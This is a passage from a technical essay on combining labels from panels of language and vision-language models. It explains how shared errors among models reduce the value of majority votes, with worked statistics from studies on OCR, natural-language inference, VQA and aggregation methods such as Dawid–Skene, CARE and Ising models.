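If each model is right with probability p = 0.7, two models that agree on a yes-or-no question are right 84% of the time, because there is only one wrong answer. With seven emotions to choose from, there are six wrong answers (m = 6), and two models that agree are right 97% of the time. With a thousand possible wrong answers, they are right 99.98% of the time. Even a short phrase has far more than a thousand possible misreadings, so two transcriptions that agree should almost certainly be right. This is why the method suits OCR better than emotion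 labelling.

Agreement is weaker evidence that a transcription is correct when models tend to make the same mistake. If half of each model's errors are the same misreading, two models that agree are right at most 96% of the time, however many other misreadings are possible. The limit would be the same if there were only four possible wrong answers. The formula also assumes that models don't tend to fail on the same items, but they did in Kohli's test of nine models.

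Zhang and colleagues' data only partly support the premise that errors scatter. The score worked almost as well when the reference models came from the same family as the model under test (AUC 0.918) as when they came from other developers (0.923). But on OCRBench-V2, the roughly 10% of questions with the most agreement had an average score of only 0.79 to 0.80, which should have been close to 1 if errors scattered. Some of the shortfall may come from strict grading or from the embeddings used on this benchmark, which can rate two different numbers as nearly identical. The rest would be questions on which the models agreed on a wrong answer.

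In transcription, a likely error is to write the word that should be on the page instead of the one printed there. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems on clearly printed pages after altering some of the words, for example by shuffling their inner letters. A model shown "prbolem" will often return "problem". Two traditional OCR programs, which recognise characters without a language model, never restored a shuffled word to its normal spelling, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of the shuffled words and olmOCR-2-7B restored 59%.

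When two models restore the same shuffled word, they give the same wrong reading. If Qwen3.5-4B and olmOCR-2-7B restored words independently, they would agree on a word that isn't on the page for 16% of shuffled words, or about seven words on an average English page with 44 shuffled ones. The true overlap is probably larger, since Lee and colleagues found that the words a related model restores are short ones. A third model that copied the page faithfully would be outvoted on all of those words. Ordinary pages contain few misprints, and the corrected word may even be preferable for training a language model. In legal documents, medical records or old manuscripts, however, the correction is an error, and the models' agreement hides it.

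Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar weakness in printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered the characters on the page, the error rates of five vision-language models rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 for two traditional recognisers. On real scans, when the vision-language models substituted one word for another, they produced a real word more often than the traditional recognisers did. The researchers caution that the models may simply be bad at unfamiliar strings of letters, and they did not measure how often two models made the same substitution. Disagreement between transcriptions easily reveals other errors, such as endless repetition or Latin letters in the middle of an Arabic line.

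Adding a traditional recogniser to the panel is therefore worth trying, because its mistakes come mostly from the shapes of letters. The recogniser has to suit the material. Kraken, trained on similar editions, had the lowest character error rate on the Arabic books, at 3.1%, while the more general Tesseract had the highest, at 24.6%.

Numbers in tables are harder to guess from context than words, so they should suit a consensus well. *Second order* describes a pipeline for rainfall tables in which five models read about 1,000 images. Where the models agree on a cell, their value becomes a training label for the next round, and the other cells stay unlabelled. But all five models had trained only on synthetic images. If the real tables contain a style of handwritten 7 that the synthetic ones lack, all five may read it as a 1, and the next round of training would use that mistake as a label.

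## Nine judges worth about two independent votes

Matching transcriptions are strong evidence that the transcription is correct, but two wrong models choosing from a short list of labels will often pick the same wrong label. The value of a vote on labels therefore depends heavily on how often the models are wrong about the same items.

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, measured this in May 2026 with the panel of nine models that labelled sentence pairs. Two came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Kohli calls them judges because panels like this often grade the output of other models. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI consist of sentence pairs, while in AlphaNLI the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. In all three datasets, 100 people labelled each item to provide the reference labels.

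### Measuring shared mistakes

Kohli marked each judge's label 1 if it differed from the reference label and 0 if it matched. The phi coefficient between two judges is the ordinary correlation between their lists of 1s and 0s. It is 0 if a mistake by one judge doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, and 1 if they make mistakes on exactly the same items. Two accurate judges will agree on most labels, but phi between them can still be 0.

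Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that turns phi into the share of items that two models both get wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Kohli's judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the MNLI items, and phi averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. If two judges are each wrong 32% of the time and have that phi, they are both wrong on about 19% of items, compared with 10% if they were independent. When one of them makes a mistake, there is a 59% chance that the other does too.

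### From phi to a number of votes

The statistician Leslie Kish worked on a similar problem in surveys. Ten people from one street tell a pollster less than ten people from ten different towns, because neighbours resemble one another. His formula gives the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average phi over all pairs.

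The formula for the effective number of votes comes from the variance of an average. The average of k independent measurements, each with variance v, has variance v/k. If every pair of measurements has correlation φ, the variance of their sum is made up of k variances of size v and k(k − 1) covariances of size φv. Dividing by k² gives the average a variance of v · (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent measurements whose average would have this variance.

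Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. As the number of judges grows, this value approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

| Judges | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

Kohli also calculated the effective number of votes for every smaller panel drawn from the nine judges, and the averages were within about 0.01 of the formula's values. Paying for nine of these judges gives only slightly more information than paying for five.

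The formula treats all pairs of judges as equally correlated, but phi ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. A second method that doesn't need this assumption gave 2.16, so the simplification made little difference. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a later paper that uses the same formula, explains that the formula describes the averaging of standardised errors and applies directly to the raw error rate only when the judges' errors have equal variances. That is roughly true of Kohli's judges, whose error rates are similar.

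The formula is about averages, but a panel decides by majority vote, so the effective number of votes is less closely tied to the panel's accuracy. In the invented panel of nine, each judge is right on 80% of easy clips and 30% of misleading ones. Its phi is 0.19, which gives 3.6 effective votes, and its majority is right about 80% of the time. Independent voters with the same overall accuracy of 70% would reach 78% with three voters and 84% with five, so the effective number is a good guide in this case, though it isn't always.

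The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.17 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature to 0.5. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

### What independent voters would have scored

Kohli then estimated how well the panel would have done if each judge had kept its own habits but made its mistakes independently of the others. One judge might often mistake neutral pairs for contradictions, for example. To capture these habits, Kohli tabulated how often each judge gave each label when the reference label was "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Each judge had separate tables for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people, so that the simulated judges would also make more mistakes on harder items. For each item, a program drew nine votes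 independently from these tables, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times.

The results, with accuracies in per cent, were:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Actual accuracy of the vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Shortfall (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |

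Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure as the 94% for MNLI, even though the judges are right only about two-thirds of the time. Nine independent voters who are each right 67.5% of the time cast at least five right votes on about 87% of items. With three labels, four right votes can also win if the five wrong votes split between the other two labels, which brings the total to about 94%.

The simulation may exaggerate the shortfall, because it measures difficulty only by how much people disagreed. A phrase that confuses every model but no person would count as easy, and the models would make the same mistake on it even though each decided alone. When Kohli used ten levels of difficulty instead of three, between 13% and 34% of the shortfall disappeared, depending on the dataset. Finer measures might explain more. The distinction matters for understanding why models fail together, but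 a builder who relies on the vote gets the same wrong labels either way.

Kohli also found that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models' labels. The comparison is rough because Kohli drew the ten at random from each item's 100 human labels and did not track individual people across items.

### The vote against the best judge

The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and lost to it on the other two datasets, by 6.5 points on SNLI and 2.5 on AlphaNLI. On another test, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, the panel scored 92.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 95.5%.

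Adding a judge can lower the panel's accuracy. Kohli removed each judge in turn on MNLI, and accuracy rose in six of the nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was more accurate than four of the other judges. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so its vote often added weight to their mistakes.

As with AI-CROWD, the best model varied by dataset (Qwen3-32B on MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI), and finding it required reference labels. A small sample of human labels would usually be enough to identify a judge 6.5 points better than the panel, but not to tell reliably whether a judge within 0.2 points of the panel is better or worse.

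### How often a unanimous vote is wrong

The panel's accuracy at each level of agreement is the most important result for quality scores. The unanimous labels, 29 of which were wrong, come from MNLI, where the other common vote splits were also less reliable than the simulation predicted.

| Split of nine votes | Items | Right | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% | almost 100% |
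| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 7 to 1 to 1 | 27 | 74.1% | 98.7% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 6 to 2 to 1 | 32 | 46.9% | 94.6% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Vote splits are still useful for choosing which items people should check. If a builder accepted every label with eight or nine votes and sent the other 503 items to people, those people would see 213 of the panel's 280 mistakes. Even if they made no errors, the other 67 mistakes would stay in the dataset. Its labels would be 93.3% accurate, and the scores would not show which ones were wrong.

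The table also shows a weakness of vote entropy. A split of 7 to 1 to 1 has a higher entropy than 7 to 2 (0.99 bits against 0.76), so an entropy score would rank it as more doubtful, but its labels were right more often. There are only 27 such items, so this could be luck. A real difference is plausible, though, because two dissenters who choose the same label are stronger evidence for it than two who choose different ones.

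All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would predict fewer than one such item. The judges all gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22, so even when they disagreed, none of them was necessarily right. On just over half of the 51, the panel's main mistake was "contradiction", although only 16.5% of reference labels are contradictions. Human annotators were also divided on most of the 51, and on average 35% of them had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these mistakes are defensible readings.

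Unanimous errors are also common in other fields. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong, and on a fourth, much harder one, 79% were. The researchers then asked again with retrieved documents that argued against the answer, which changed only 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Simply telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers.

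*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found something similar with images. On 134 of the 1,500 questions in the MMStar benchmark, every usable answer from three models was the same and contradicted the reference label. Some of those reference labels may be wrong, so the audit calls the questions candidates for checking. But when two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance, so shared mistakes are also a plausible explanation.

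### The items that every model gets wrong

If no model on a panel gives the right answer, choosing among their answers cannot produce it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to set an upper limit on accuracy. If all the models are wrong on a share β of items, any majority vote, weighted vote or rule that picks one model per item has an accuracy of at most 1 − β.

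Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition maths problems that require a written answer. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so any such rule could gain at most 11.2 points. Because 17 is a small count, the 95% confidence interval for β is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

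Chen proves that β cannot be calculated from pairwise correlations, such as the phi values, for three or more models. The proof contains an example with three models and four yes-or-no questions. Panels X and Y each have models A, B and C, and the table lists the models that get each question wrong.

| Question | Wrong in panel X | Wrong in panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
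| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on one. Independent errors would give the same overlap (½ × ½ = ¼), so every phi is 0 and the formula gives three effective votes for both panels. But β is 0 for panel X and 25% for panel Y.

Panel X's vote is right only on question 1, because two of its three models are wrong on each of the others. Panel Y's vote is right on three questions. Panel X has the higher ceiling, but its vote is less accurate, 25% against 75%. Neither phi nor β alone is enough to predict this.

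On real models, the pairwise correlations underestimated how often the models failed together. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations in Chen's maths data predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1% of problems, less than half the actual share. There was no gap for pairs of models, but it widened as Chen added more. Nearly all the models seem to fail on some of the same problems, and pairwise correlations capture this poorly.

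The format of the question also affects whether every model misses the same question. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions from a list of options, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options and gave the same questions to 18 models. A panel of five models graded the answers and found that all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. With a list of options and dozens of models, at least one model will often pick the right answer by luck.

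When judges label from a fixed list, at least one will often pick the right label, so the ceiling is often high, but the vote may fall far short of it. Kohli's panel had a ceiling of 94.9% on MNLI and scored 72.0%. On 229 of its 280 mistakes, at least one judge had given the right label but was outvoted. Those items are a good reason to send split votes to a person or a stronger model, and either can give an answer the panel didn't. The ceiling also doesn't apply to character-by-character voting on transcriptions, which can produce a correct text that no single model wrote.

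### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A test with newer models shows how far the vote can fall below the ceiling. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written by lawyers and law students and reviewed by experts. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%.

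Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, since models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure would be weaker evidence if it includes questions that only one model missed, which the paper doesn't specify. The panel also included weak models such as Command R, which scored 0.577. The vote scored about ten points above the average model but below the best four, so the weak models probably account for part of the loss. It is hard to judge how much without a vote among the best four alone.

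There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and not all of those were failures of legal knowledge. One referred to a government resolution that the models had not received, and Manrique and colleagues describe another as ambiguous. Faults in the questions and in the reference labels affect any ceiling calculated from those labels.

It seems that voting can fail to help even without a larger difference in quality between members. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that a vote of twelve models on medical questions scored 88.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from the best single model's 88.3%. The best possible four-model panel, chosen with hindsight, scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the best model.

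### How far the numbers carry over

Kohli's figures do not transfer directly to a new dataset. The models tested are well behind the best of late 2026, and the tasks use only text. The errors of a video panel might be more independent if its members work from different channels, as DDEP's do.

The items were also unusually contested. Kohli drew them in equal thirds from those with low, medium and high disagreement among people, and only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had agreement from at least 80% of annotators. A builder labelling less contested items should expect fewer errors than Kohli found. The judges' votes would probably still be dependent, because the effective number of votes was only 2.67 even on those 179 items.

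A panel can be useful even when it is worth only a few independent votes, and the best example is a study from Amazon. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check facts about 12,726 products. A judge might have to decide whether a listing supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The average phi between the 21 judges was 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes, only slightly more than Kohli's nine judges. Their majority vote was still 95.2% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

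Part of that lead comes from how the study made its reference labels. The program that generated the synthetic products also assigned each one a label. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review when the vote matched it, which happened for 88.9% of the products, and an expert decided the rest. Any mistake that the vote shared with the program therefore counted as correct, and a judge that avoided the mistake was marked wrong. From an audit of 400 accepted labels, the researchers estimate that such mistakes affect about 2.1% of all products. The best judge would have to be right on roughly three-quarters of those products to match the vote, which is possible but seems unlikely.

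The audit also included 100 accepted labels on which all 21 judges had agreed, and neither of two annotators overturned any of them. This is much better than Kohli's one error in eleven, although finding no errors in 100 labels is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The questions were more factual than Kohli's, and every label in the audit had also matched the label from the generating program, which was further evidence that Kohli's judges did not have.

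## Seventeen vision-language models, and voting rules that allow for shared errors

Panels of models that label images share mistakes, as Kohli's text-labelling judges did, partly because many panels contain several versions of the same model. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured this effect with 17 vision-language models, which take in an image and a question and answer in text.

The 17 models come from eight families, each a line of models that share an architecture, a training method and much of their training data. Five belong to Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and three of those five are 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their extra training. Two other entries are the same Molmo model with and without a specially written prompt.

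All 17 models answered three sets of questions. VQAv2 has 20,001 questions about photographs, TextVQA has 5,000 that require reading text in the image, and GQA has 12,578 about objects and how they relate to one another. On VQAv2, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.67 for models from the same family and 0.53 for models from different families. Bugaud estimates that the panel is equivalent to 2.86 independent voters. The formula that gave Kohli's nine judges 2.18 independent votes would give this panel fewer than two.

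Family membership accounts only for the increase from 0.53 to 0.67. The 0.53 is the larger problem, because it means models from unrelated developers also tend to fail on the same photographs.

### When the majority outvotes the best model

Bugaud's baseline is a vote that weights a model with accuracy p by log(p/(1 − p)), which is the right weight if errors are independent. On VQAv2, the best model has an accuracy of 86.3% and a weight of 1.84, and the weakest has an accuracy of 60.4% and a weight of 0.42. The weighted vote scored 86.70%, compared with 86.29% for the best model alone and 86.25% for a vote with equal weights.

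Bugaud sorted the questions into five groups to find out why the vote gained so little. The scores in the table are percentages, and they are below 100 even where the answers are right because VQAv2 gives partial credit for an answer that only some of the human annotators gave.

| Group of questions | Share | Best model | Weighted vote | One vote per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model right | 41.6% | 97.8 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
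| Best model and vote both right | 47.7% | 91.5 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
| Best model right, vote wrong | 2.5% | 78.9 | 0 | 26.0 |
| Best model wrong, another model right | 7.1% | 0 | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| Every model wrong | 1.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vote scores zero on the 2.5% by definition, because that group contains only questions that the vote got wrong, though Bugaud describes the zero as a catastrophic failure. The best model scores zero on the 7.1% for the same reason. The comparison should rest on the size of the two groups. Compared with the best model, the vote loses about 2.0 points of overall accuracy on the 2.5% and gains about 2.2 on the 7.1%, so the two nearly cancel.

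### One vote per family

Bugaud's remedy resembles the staged vote of Camuffo and colleagues, with an extra stage for families. Models vote within each family first, and then the families vote. Suppose nine models answer the question "What is the boy holding?" Family A has five models, family B has two, and families C and D have one each. All five models in family A answer "umbrella" and the other four answer "kite". "Umbrella" wins by 5 to 4 if every model has one vote, but "kite" wins by 3 to 1 if every family has one vote. A family whose models disagree votes for their most popular answer, so family A would still vote for "umbrella" if only three of its five models gave that answer.

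If the boy is holding a kite, the family vote has corrected a mistake that one family made five times, but if he is holding an umbrella, it has discarded five right answers. In the real test, each family's vote was also weighted according to how accurate its internal vote was.

The family vote scored slightly lower overall than the weighted vote, with 86.57% against 86.70%. It gained 26 points on the 2.5% of questions where the weighted vote had failed, and lost 1.5 points on the 47.7% where both the best model and the weighted vote were right. Across all questions, that is a gain of 0.65 points and a loss of 0.72. The overall score is the fair comparison, because a new rule can hardly do worse on questions that the old rule got wrong, or much better on questions that it got right.

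The table shows how this and several other rules did on all three sets.

| Rule | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29 | 82.88 | 64.25 |
| Weighted vote | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| One vote per family | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
| One vote per family, strong families favoured | 87.19 | 85.27 | 64.27 |
| Weighted vote, large families discounted | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |
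| Classifier trained on reference labels | 87.38 | 86.48 | 66.47 |

Treating families equally favors weak ones. On TextVQA, Phi-4 was right only 46.4% of the time, yet it was a family by itself. Bugaud therefore tried raising each family's weight to a power. A family with 85% accuracy has about four times the weight of one with 60.4%, and squaring the weights makes that about 17 times. Raising the weights to a power gave the best result on VQAv2 of any rule without training, but it didn't help on TextVQA.

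A milder correction keeps one vote per model but divides each model's weight by a power of its family's size, so a Qwen2.5-VL model counts for about half as much as before. It also gives more weight to families with at least one strong member. This rule beat the weighted vote on all three sets, but by at most 0.31 points.

A smaller panel may be the simplest alternative. On VQAv2, a weighted vote of four models from four families scored 87.19%, and the score fell to 86.70% as the panel grew to all 17. A panel with the best model from each of the eight families scored 86.63%. It also matched the full panel on GQA, but was 0.74 points behind on TextVQA, where several of the best models at reading text were Qwen2.5-VL models.

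All of these weights depend on each model's accuracy, which Bugaud calculated from the reference labels for the test questions. Bugaud calls several of the rules "training-free", but they still need labels, so somebody with a new collection of clips would need to have people label a sample. With 200 labelled clips, each model's accuracy would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way, which is too much to rank models of similar quality.

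### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

Builders who have no reference labels can try to estimate each model's accuracy from the votes. The best-known method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who wanted to estimate the error rates of human observers. Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues (2026), in *Label Curation Using Agentic AI*, apply it to labels from vision and video models. It has four steps:

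1. Guess a label for every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each model's error rates, such as how often it answers "neutral" when the label is "fear".
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, so that votes from more accurate models count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

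In a made-up example, models A, B and C label 20 clips as "fear" or "neutral". All three agree on ten clips. B disagrees with the other two on four, C on another four, and A on the last two. To keep the arithmetic short, each model has a single accuracy, and the two labels are equally common.

The first guess is that the majority's labels are correct, which makes A right on 18 of the 20 clips (90%) and B and C each right on 16 (80%). On the two clips where A disagrees with the others, A's vote multiplies the odds of its label by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the votes of B and C each divide them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds are 9/16, so A's label has a 36% chance of being right. The next round uses these probabilities to re-estimate the accuracies.

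| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 74% | 52% |
| Final | 95% | 72% | 72% |

By the fourth round A's label is more likely, and the final result differs from the majority vote on both clips. This happens because B and C each agree with A on 14 clips but with each other on only 12. If the three models make their mistakes independently, the one that the others agree with most must be the most accurate.

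That assumption can lead to wrong estimates when models share errors. Suppose A and B are two versions of one model and give identical answers on all 20 clips, while C disagrees with them on six. The method will estimate that A and B are always right and that C is right 70% of the time. But the votes would be the same if C were always right and A and B had made the same six mistakes. The method can't distinguish these cases and always favours the copies.

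### Results on real panels

Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method on the panel of nine judges, along with a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy on reference labels. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
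| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Neither rule closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent voters would have reached, and on MNLI the Dawid–Skene method did worse than the plain majority. Weighting by accuracy changed little, probably because the judges were similarly accurate (64% to 72% on MNLI) and so had similar weights. Kohli also tried weights that penalise correlated judges, which closed about 21% of the gap on the chatbot replies but did worse than the plain majority on AlphaNLI.

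Ghosh and colleagues report better results. On 1,000 short videos with 60 possible labels, seven models reached an accuracy of 93.8% with the Dawid–Skene method and 92.4% with a majority vote, a difference of 14 videos. On three sets of images the gains were larger, at 4.5 to 5.8 points. But those panels had only four labellers, so two-against-two ties must have been common, and a rule that takes account of each labeller's accuracy will break ties better than one that doesn't. One of the four labellers on a set of bird photographs was a program that gave the right label 60% of the time and otherwise guessed, and the Dawid–Skene method is good at discounting a labeller like that. These results don't test what happens when good models make the same mistake.

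*Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation* (Liu and Hou, 2026) combined labels from twelve small models, and the combination beat the individual models at classifying sentences from research papers. GPT-4 supplied the reference labels for the new dataset, so any mistake the small models shared with GPT-4 counted as correct.

### Allowing for shared biases

Two methods from 2026 drop the independence assumption. If several judges of chatbot replies all give higher scores to long ones, their scores will rise together when a reply is good and also when it is merely long. The Dawid–Skene method has only one hidden quantity, the true label, so it treats all of this agreement as evidence about quality. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for several hidden factors, including quality.

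Their software starts from a table of how each pair of judges' scores vary together after accounting for the other judges' scores. It splits this table into two parts. The first has few nonzero entries and captures links between particular judges, such as two versions of a model. The second captures a handful of factors that affect many judges. The software then picks the factor that represents quality and weights each judge by how strongly its scores follow that factor.

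Zhao and colleagues can't tell from the scores alone which factor is quality, so they assume it is the strongest one. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method will measure length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt. On a set of peer reviews, one of the factors the method set aside had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which is at least the sort of bias the method is meant to remove.

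The tests of *CARE* covered 12 datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On the six datasets with numerical scores, its error was 5% to 33% lower than that of simple averaging. The headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to a majority vote on a single dataset. On that dataset, averaging was already much better than voting, and *CARE* improved on averaging by 9%.

The other six datasets had yes-or-no labels or asked which of two answers was better. *CARE* has two versions, and the better one on each dataset beat all the other rules on five of the six. Someone without reference labels wouldn't know which version was better, and the gap can be large. On a set of forum answers, one version scored 54.3% and the other 69.5%, while the majority vote scored 62.6%. The more reliable version, which depends on finding three groups of judges that are independent of one another, beat the majority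 vote on all six datasets. On two sets of questions about chatbot safety, the Dawid–Skene method scored about 55% where the majority vote scored 70%, so assuming that judges err independently can make the labels much worse.

### Allowing for links between pairs of judges

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) instead uses an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Here the judges, which vote 0 or 1, take the place of the atoms. Each judge has a number for how readily it votes 1, and each pair of judges has a number, which can be negative, for how strongly they tend to vote 1 together. The software estimates these numbers from votes on unlabelled items, using an iterative procedure like Dawid and Skene's.

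In their example, this reverses the answer. Three judges vote 0, 1 and 1 on an item, and both labels are equally likely beforehand. The table shows how often each vote occurs for each true label.

| | If the true label is 0 | If the true label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 votes 0 | 8.5% | 72.0% |
| Judge 2 votes 1 | 2.8% | 38.3% |
| Judge 3 votes 1 | 98.0% | 25.5% |
| All three, if the judges were independent | 0.23% | 7.0% |
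| All three, in fact | 0.48% | 0.02% |

A rule that assumes independence multiplies the three rates and gives label 1 a probability of 96.8%. The majority vote is also 1. But judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, and judges 2 and 3 almost never vote 1 together. When the true label is 1, judge 3 hardly ever votes 1 unless judge 1 does too, so the votes 0, 1, 1 occur on only 0.02% of items. They are 25 times as common when the true label is 0, and the correct probability of label 1 is 3.8%.

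The numbers are invented, and judges 1 and 3 vote for the wrong label most of the time. Few builders would accept such judges in a real panel. The example proves that ignoring dependence between judges can reverse an answer, but not that this happens often.

The tests on real data used ten judges: three Claude models, three Llama models, two DeepSeek models and two open-weight OpenAI models. The figures are percentage accuracies, and the Ising column is for the version that lets the links between judges differ by label.

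| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, judges assumed independent | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
| Is a news summary accurate? | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.1 |

Gains of six to ten points over the weighted vote are far larger than any Kohli got from reweighting judges. Kohli argues that no weighting can make a panel worth about two independent votes worth three, but didn't test this method. The majority vote is a weak baseline here. About half of the summaries were accurate, so its 56.1% is barely better than chance, which is strange for a panel that includes Claude Opus 4.5. Perhaps several judges shared a bias, and the Ising model corrected for it. The comparison also omits the best single judge, so it is unclear whether the ten judges together did better than Claude Opus 4.5 alone.

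The method as tested handles only two labels. It also needs plenty of data, because the version in the table estimates a separate number for each pair of judges and each label, and ten judges form 45 pairs. Seven emotions would require a more general model with many more numbers to estimate.

None of these methods avoids the problem with the two copies. Different combinations of accuracy and shared error can produce the same votes, so choosing between them from the votes alone requires an assumption. Having people label a few dozen of the items on which two methods disagree would be a cheap way to find out which assumption is better.

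### Where shared errors come from

It would be better to avoid shared errors than to allow for them, but a builder then needs to know which models are likely to make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models) and the other by Stanford University (71 models). When two models on the Stanford leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

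Some of the overlap has an obvious cause. Two Llama models, one built on the other, picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. When both were wrong, a panel that included them for diversity would almost always have counted the same wrong answer twice.

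They then estimated which characteristics of a pair of models predict this kind of agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture 7.6. Agreement was also about 5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Stanford leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 13 points and a shared developer only 2.2. Models seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate, regardless of who develops them.

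Kohli's judges fit this pattern. Pairs from the same developer had an average phi of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, but each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different developers. The highest phi, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, so one vote per family would have done little for this panel.

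Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the link between models from the same developer varies in strength by task. Pairs from the same developer were barely more alike than other pairs on question answering, but clearly more alike on the toxicity task. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, however, had the strongest link of all 45 pairs on every task.

### Choosing a panel

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if models' errors were independent, the best panel of five would be the five most accurate models. When errors overlap, they recommend starting with the most accurate model and repeatedly adding whichever model provides the most new information about the right answer, given the votes already on the panel.

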